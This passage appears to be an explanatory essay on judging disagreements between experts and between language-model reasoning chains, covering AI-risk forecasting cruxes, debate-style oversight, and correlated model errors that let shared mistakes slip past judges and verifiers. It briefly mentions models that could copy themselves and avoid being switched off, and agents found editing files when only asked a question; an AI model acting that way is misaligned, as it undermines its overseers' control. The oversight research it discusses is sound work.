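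Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results. In the survey behind *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did, which is close to what Christiano hopes for.

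### How the forecasters scored cruxes

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four questions examined in depth. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the value of information, which measures how much one person's forecast would change on average if they learned the answer. Let C be the possible crux and U the catastrophe. The figures in their example fit the standard formula for expected information:

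VOI = P(C) × K(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where K(p, q) = p log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and a crux a 35% chance. They would raise their forecast of the catastrophe to 28% if the crux happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The formula gives the crux a value of 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen has a value of 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the maximum. The median for each person's best crux was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics.

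A claim can matter a lot to one side without explaining the disagreement. Both groups gave a 5% chance that researchers would find by 2030 a convincing theoretical way to make AI's goals match people's. Finding one would lower the concerned group's median forecast to 2%, but wouldn't change the sceptics' median.

A different score, the value of discrimination, therefore measures how much closer two people would be on average after learning the answer. The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows the forecasts of the pair with the median score:

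| | Before | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's forecast | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Concerned participant's forecast | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's estimates into a 22% chance of "yes" and reported that the gap would shrink by 5.35% on average, to 21.48 points. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives about 21.7 points. The figures probably differ because their score measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best crux accounts for about a twentieth of the gap. Learning the answer would help mainly if it is "no", because a "yes" would push this pair further apart.

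Learning the answers to some cruxes would widen the gap on average. One such crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. Learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by 10.33%, because the concerned participant would take it seriously and the sceptic would ignore it.

### Does this show that the disagreement is diffuse?

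The low scores are consistent with many small differences, but they don't prove that this is the cause. Events before 2030 may be weak evidence about the rest of the century, and a better crux might concern a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) also argues that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question whose answer would greatly reduce the gap on average, because otherwise they would already disagree less. The study didn't measure how the cruxes were related, so adding up their shares wouldn't show how much they explain together.

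The forecasts behind the scores are also unstable. One question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast of a catastrophe if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a very similar question. A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, came out in 2025.

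When participants were asked about a longer period, much of their dispute turned out to be about timing. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the median sceptic gave 30%. But the concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

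The groups also started from different assumptions about what needed explaining. Sceptics tended to think that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, while concerned participants thought it would survive only if many things went right. If a catastrophe requires four independent events that each have a 50% chance, its probability is about 6%. If survival requires four such events, the probability of a catastrophe is about 94%. The two calculations concern different events, so a judge cannot compare them step by step and must first ask which set of events describes the problem better.

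### What a judge can do instead of one check

It makes sense to check whether the disagreement comes from a single step before starting a halving search. The judge can ask both sides for their probability at the start and at a few later points, convert the answers to log-odds, and measure the gap. In the portrait example, the gap starts at 0 and grows by 1 every 5 items, reaching 4 after 20 items, so there is no sudden split to search for. A gap that is already large at the start suggests that the two sides began with different assumptions. If nearly all the growth falls between two points, the judge can search there. If the gap grows in several distinct jumps, like the repeated splits that researchers have looked for in models' hidden states, the judge can search for each one separately.

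If both sides have given each item a weight, the judge can also rank the items by their share of the gap:

share of item i = (A's weight − B's weight for item i) / total gap.

Suppose the differences are 1.6 for one item, 0.8 for another and 0.1 for each of 16 more. The total is again 4, but checking the top two items covers 60% of it. In the portrait example, checking two items covers only 10%. Some shares may be negative, because A may be more favourable than B on most items but less favourable on others.

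For chains written by language models, a developer could estimate each step's share of the disagreement by replacing one side's version of the step with the other's and rerunning the chain from there. The shares may not add up to the whole disagreement if the steps overlap. For example, two letters that repeat the same rumour count as little more than one, so correcting the weight of either has less effect if the other remains.

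When the shares are all small, the judge can weigh a random sample of items independently. Suppose the judge gives five of the 20 items weights of 0.10, −0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The average is 0.04, which implies a total of 0.8 for all 20, or a probability of 69%. The standard error of the total is about 0.5, so probabilities from 57% to 79% are within one standard error. A small bias in the judge also matters, because overrating every item by 0.05 would add 1 to the total, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%.

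To learn which expert to trust, the judge could instead count how often each expert's weights were closer to the judge's own. Five checks are too few, because even if both experts were equally reliable, a particular one would be closer in at least four of them 19% of the time.

Sometimes the most accurate finding is that the dispute has no single source. For the portrait, the judge could report that the experts differ by 4 units of log-odds, that no item accounts for more than 5% of this, and that a sample of five suggests a probability of about 69%, with a wide margin of error. Anyone acting on the report can then ask whether the remaining disagreement affects their decision. One of the sceptics in the forecasting study thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

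## What the judge needs to see, and errors both chains share

When a disagreement comes down to one step, the judge needs enough of the surrounding argument to rule on it. Chain B in the school trip example includes £50 for 10 adult tickets. On its own, this step looks fine, because 10 × £5 is £50. Only a judge who knows that adults enter free can see the mistake.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle with the same problem. The goal is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. One model argued for 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which is correct arithmetic but leaves out a 7. The other found (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. A judge who saw the first equation without the rules would accept it.

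A correct step can also look wrong out of context. The classic proof that there are infinitely many primes starts by assuming there are only finitely many. Multiplying them all together and adding 1 then gives a number that no prime divides. Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so a judge who saw only this step would reject it. But the step follows from the assumption, and the contradiction shows that the assumption is false.

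To avoid both mistakes, the judge should receive:

1. the original question, with all its conditions
2. the premises that the disputed step uses and both sides accept, including any temporary assumption
3. the meaning that each side gives to the main words and symbols
4. both versions of the step, in the original wording
5. what each side says follows from its version

The last item shows whether the dispute matters. A judge who can see that 130 people and 140 people both need three buses, and who has time for only one check, can skip the headcount and look at the tickets. Including the next step or two is usually enough. It is better to leave out the final answers and vote counts that AgentAuditor's packets include.

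Both sides should approve the list of agreed premises, because a debater who chose them alone could leave out an inconvenient one. Cross-examination can settle what a word meant. The judge should also have the full text, in case both sides have overlooked a condition.

### Letting the two sides resolve it first

Jiang and colleagues tested a procedure in which two models, called consultants, try to settle their disagreement before a weaker model judges it. It has three stages:

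1. Each consultant answers a multiple-choice question independently and gives its reasoning in four or five steps.
2. Each then reads the other's latest answer and reasoning. It lists every specific conflict, says which side has the stronger argument on each, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. This continues until they agree, for at most five turns.
3. The judge reads both final positions and chooses an answer. It can overrule the consultants even if they agree.

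The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level problems. The researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two consultants was right at first. They compared the procedure with a debate, in which each consultant had to defend its original answer for five rounds, and with independent advice, in which each wrote five rounds of argument without seeing the other's. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows how often they chose the right answer.

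| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Independent advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

One of the two original answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have given 50% accuracy, about the same as debate. Disagreement resolution did better, but for the first pair independent advice did better still. Always following the stronger consultant would have beaten every method on average, although a judge may not know which consultant is stronger.

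Jiang and colleagues also tested a version in which each consultant was right about half the time, so that judges could not gain by favouring one of them. Across the twelve results, accuracy averaged about 59% for disagreement resolution and 42% for debate. The discussions therefore did more than pass on the stronger model's answers. But with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was only about 35%, so the discussion left the judges less accurate than if they had guessed.

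These results are little evidence of how well a judge rules on an isolated step, because the judges rarely had to rule on one. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini accepted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases and had only 12 open disputes to settle. Accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the consultants persuaded each other of the right answer.

The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. The researchers converted "high" confidence to a probability of 0.75 and measured the squared error. A model that always said "high" would score 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have claimed high confidence nearly every time.

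The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution was 6.3 percentage points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. All the judges were models, and the students who tested the *Reasoning Consensus* graphs had to locate a split but didn't have to decide which side was right. It therefore remains unclear whether people judge an isolated step better than two whole arguments.

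### When the dispute is about the rules

Even a judge with all the relevant context may be unable to settle a step if the two sides apply different standards. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems that experts had already graded from 0 to 7. A proof passed if it scored at least 6. When Grayzel counted a proof as passing only if all three models passed it, the combined verdict differed from the expert's on 121 proofs.

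He then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade 40 of these again without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the expert on 22 and with the three models on 18. Forty coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 64% of the time, so the result does not show that either side was generally right.

GPT-5.5 typically reconstructed the argument, accepted most of it, and based its verdict on one technical decision, such as whether the writer could cite a well-known theorem without proving it. If a proof relies on Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, both sides may agree that the theorem is true and that the conclusion follows from it. The judge can then identify which rule is in question by finding the disputed step, but whoever set the problem has to supply the answer.

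Some of the disagreements arose simply because the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that they passed and the expert failed, 32 had an expert grade of 4 or 5, which the models had to round up or down. When GPT-5.5 agreed with the expert that such proofs should fail, it gave 0 or 1, on average 2.9 points away from the expert's grade.

Disputes over rules also occur outside mathematics. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a model and a person checked logs for agents that edited files when the user had only asked a question. They disagreed three times, always about edits to comments or documents, which don't change what a program does. The written rule covered any edit, but the person had assumed that these didn't count.

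Clearer rules can help only if they express what people want. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote grading guidelines without seeing any human grades. The rewritten guidelines made five model judges agree more with one another, but not with people. If the standard is unclear, the judge can give a conditional ruling, such as "the proof is complete if the writer may cite Dirichlet's theorem", and let the person who needs the answer decide whether the condition holds.

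### What agreement hides

Both sides may also accept a false premise, and comparing the chains will never reveal it. Suppose both writers in the school trip example misread the price of a bus as £410. Chain A then gets £1,830 and chain B £1,880. The judge correctly rules against chain B on the tickets and accepts £1,830, but the trip actually costs £1,800. If both writers had also made chain B's mistake of charging for the adults, they would have agreed on £1,880 and there would have been no disagreement to judge.

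A comparison reveals fewer errors when the chains often make the same mistake. Suppose each chain answers 20 out of 100 questions incorrectly. The table compares two cases, assuming that whenever both chains are wrong, they have made the same error.

| Out of 100 questions | Same error on 4 | Same error on 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both chains are right | 64 | 72 |
| Only chain A is wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Only chain B is wrong | 16 | 8 |
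| Both make the same error | 4 | 12 |
| Share of chain A's errors that disagreement exposes | 80% | 40% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

If e is each chain's error rate and s is the rate of shared errors, disagreement exposes 1 − s/e of one chain's errors. Suppose e is 20%. If the errors are independent, s is 4% (20% of 20%), and disagreement exposes 80% of one chain's errors. If s is 12%, disagreement exposes only 40%. The chains then disagree half as often, which may look like a sign of reliability, although each is wrong as often as before. Even so, agreement lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to 14%.

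### How often models make the same mistake

Two runs of one model are the easiest pair to produce, but they often make the same error. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked Qwen3-8B to answer questions directly and then to reason before answering. After reasoning, it gave the same wrong answer on 26% of the questions it had first got wrong in one set and 62% in another. When they sampled 20 solutions per question and the majority was wrong, the wrong solutions often all had the same answer.

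Shen and Yao use a quantity called the truth margin to work out when more runs will help:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p).

Here p is the share of answers that are right, and κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most common wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and κ is 0.9, the margin is 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14. The most common wrong answer then appears more often than the right one, so taking more runs makes it more likely to win a vote. A group of different models with the same accuracy and a κ of 0.4 would have a margin of 0.16, so more votes would make the right answer more likely to win.

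Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder one, where 0 would mean independent errors. The second case in the table above corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong, these correlations imply that both fail on about 10 or 11 questions out of 100.

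When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, but not always. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Across 349 models and questions with up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

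Combining these results gives a rough estimate of how many errors a comparison can catch. If two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, fail together on 11, and give the same answer on 60% of those 11, they share about 7 errors. Disagreement would then expose about two-thirds of each model's errors. On the other 4 joint failures, the models disagree and both are wrong. The studies used different models and questions, and the rate at which models that fail together give the same answer varies by field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

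Multiple-choice tests may also hide joint failures, because a model can guess the right option. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions with and without the options. Every model failed on 10 of the questions without the options, but on practically none with them. Written derivations are more like the test without options, although when all the models get an open question wrong, their answers can differ in more ways. In forecasting, where there are no options, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors.

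Some apparent errors are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the study found cases where they agreed because the test was flawed. The measured rates may therefore overstate how often models are wrong together.

### Do better models share more errors?

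Most of the evidence suggests that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after allowing for shared developers and, where they had the data, similar designs and sizes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Shen and Yao found that larger models' wrong answers were more concentrated across repeated runs.

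The questions may explain part of this. A strong model answers the easy ones correctly, so its remaining errors are on questions where one wrong option is especially tempting. Two strong models could then choose the same wrong option without having much else in common.

There is also a possible counterexample in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the correlation between those of a group of weaker models averaged 0.84 after allowing for question difficulty. But this is one pair on 62 questions, and the study measured the size of the deviations instead of counting identical wrong answers.

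Agreement between better models can be more reliable even if they share a larger proportion of their errors. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong and share 8 of these errors. Disagreement exposes 60% of each model's errors, and about 11% of the agreed answers are wrong. Two better models each get 5 wrong and share 3.5 of these errors on average. Disagreement exposes only 30% of each model's errors, but fewer than 4% of the agreed answers are wrong. Comparing the better models is less useful because they make fewer errors and share most of them.

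### Looking for errors in the agreed part

Agreed steps are less likely to be wrong than disputed ones, but there are usually many more of them. In the CoEvo experiments, about 44% of disputed steps and 9% of agreed steps were wrong. At those rates, a pair of chains with 10 disputed steps and 150 agreed ones would have about 4 errors in the disputed steps and 13 or 14 in the agreed ones. Many of these would be harmless, but a judge who checks only disputed steps could easily miss one that decides the answer.

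The easiest remedy is to check the agreed premises in the judge's packet against their source. Anyone who compared the £410 bus price with the original question would find the mistake in a few seconds. Errors in the agreed calculations take more work to find.

Using two different models instead of two runs of one should reduce shared errors, but choosing models from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. On Chen's mixed set, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On the harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had small models estimate quantities, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public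 text and often start from the same base models. It cites a finding that combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

A developer with a few hundred questions and known answers can count the errors that two models share. Without such a set, the style of the models' writing may give a weak hint. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and compressed their answers, separately and in pairs. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance between two texts is

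(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is 300/500, or 0.6. Texts that share many patterns would compress better together, so their distance would be smaller. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came only from character frequencies.

They compared this distance with how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, beyond what their error rates and the appeal of each wrong answer would predict. On a scale from 0 (no excess) to 1 (the maximum), the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different scored 0.086. The score barely changed with differences in the meaning of the answers (0.141 and 0.139). So choosing models that write differently may help, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected.

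A vote among different models can still be inaccurate if some are much weaker than others. In Chen's tests, a vote among three models did worse on average than the best of the three. When he chose models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different ones was right about 2.7 percentage points more often than a vote among three runs of the best one. A gap in accuracy matters less when a judge checks the disputed step instead of counting votes. A weaker second model can still expose an error in the first, but it will also lead to more disputes in which the first was right.

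Shen and Yao treat a solution as unstable if an answer taken partway through a model's reasoning differs from its final answer. Three other models then solve the question without seeing either answer, and their votes decide the result. This method beat ordinary reasoning in 12 of 14 tests, with average gains of 3.05 and 2.45 percentage points for two base models, and used the other models on only about 17% of questions. Some of the gain may come from using stronger models, since one of the three had 70 billion weights and the base models had only 4 and 8 billion. If the partial and final answers match, the method accepts the answer without a check, so it misses errors that the model makes early and keeps.

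A verifier can examine the agreed steps, but it may have the same blind spots as the models that wrote them. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, marking another model's answer right if it matched the judge's own. This method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's company, because it counted shared errors as right. A verifier should therefore come from a different model family than the chains did and, where possible, work out a step before seeing the chains' versions.

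Even then, it will miss many errors. At its PRMBench rates, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would find about 4 of the 14 errors in 150 agreed steps and raise about 6 false alarms. The judge would then have about 10 steps to check instead of 150, but about 10 errors would remain in the other 140.

Random checks don't depend on any model's judgement. A few of them are unlikely to find a rare error, as with the 1,000-step argument, but checks across many pairs of chains can show how often agreed steps are wrong. Suppose a developer compares thousands of pairs and has a person check one randomly chosen agreed step from each of 100 pairs. If all 100 are right, the error rate among agreed steps is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. The sample should include pairs with matching final answers, since a judge would otherwise never see them.
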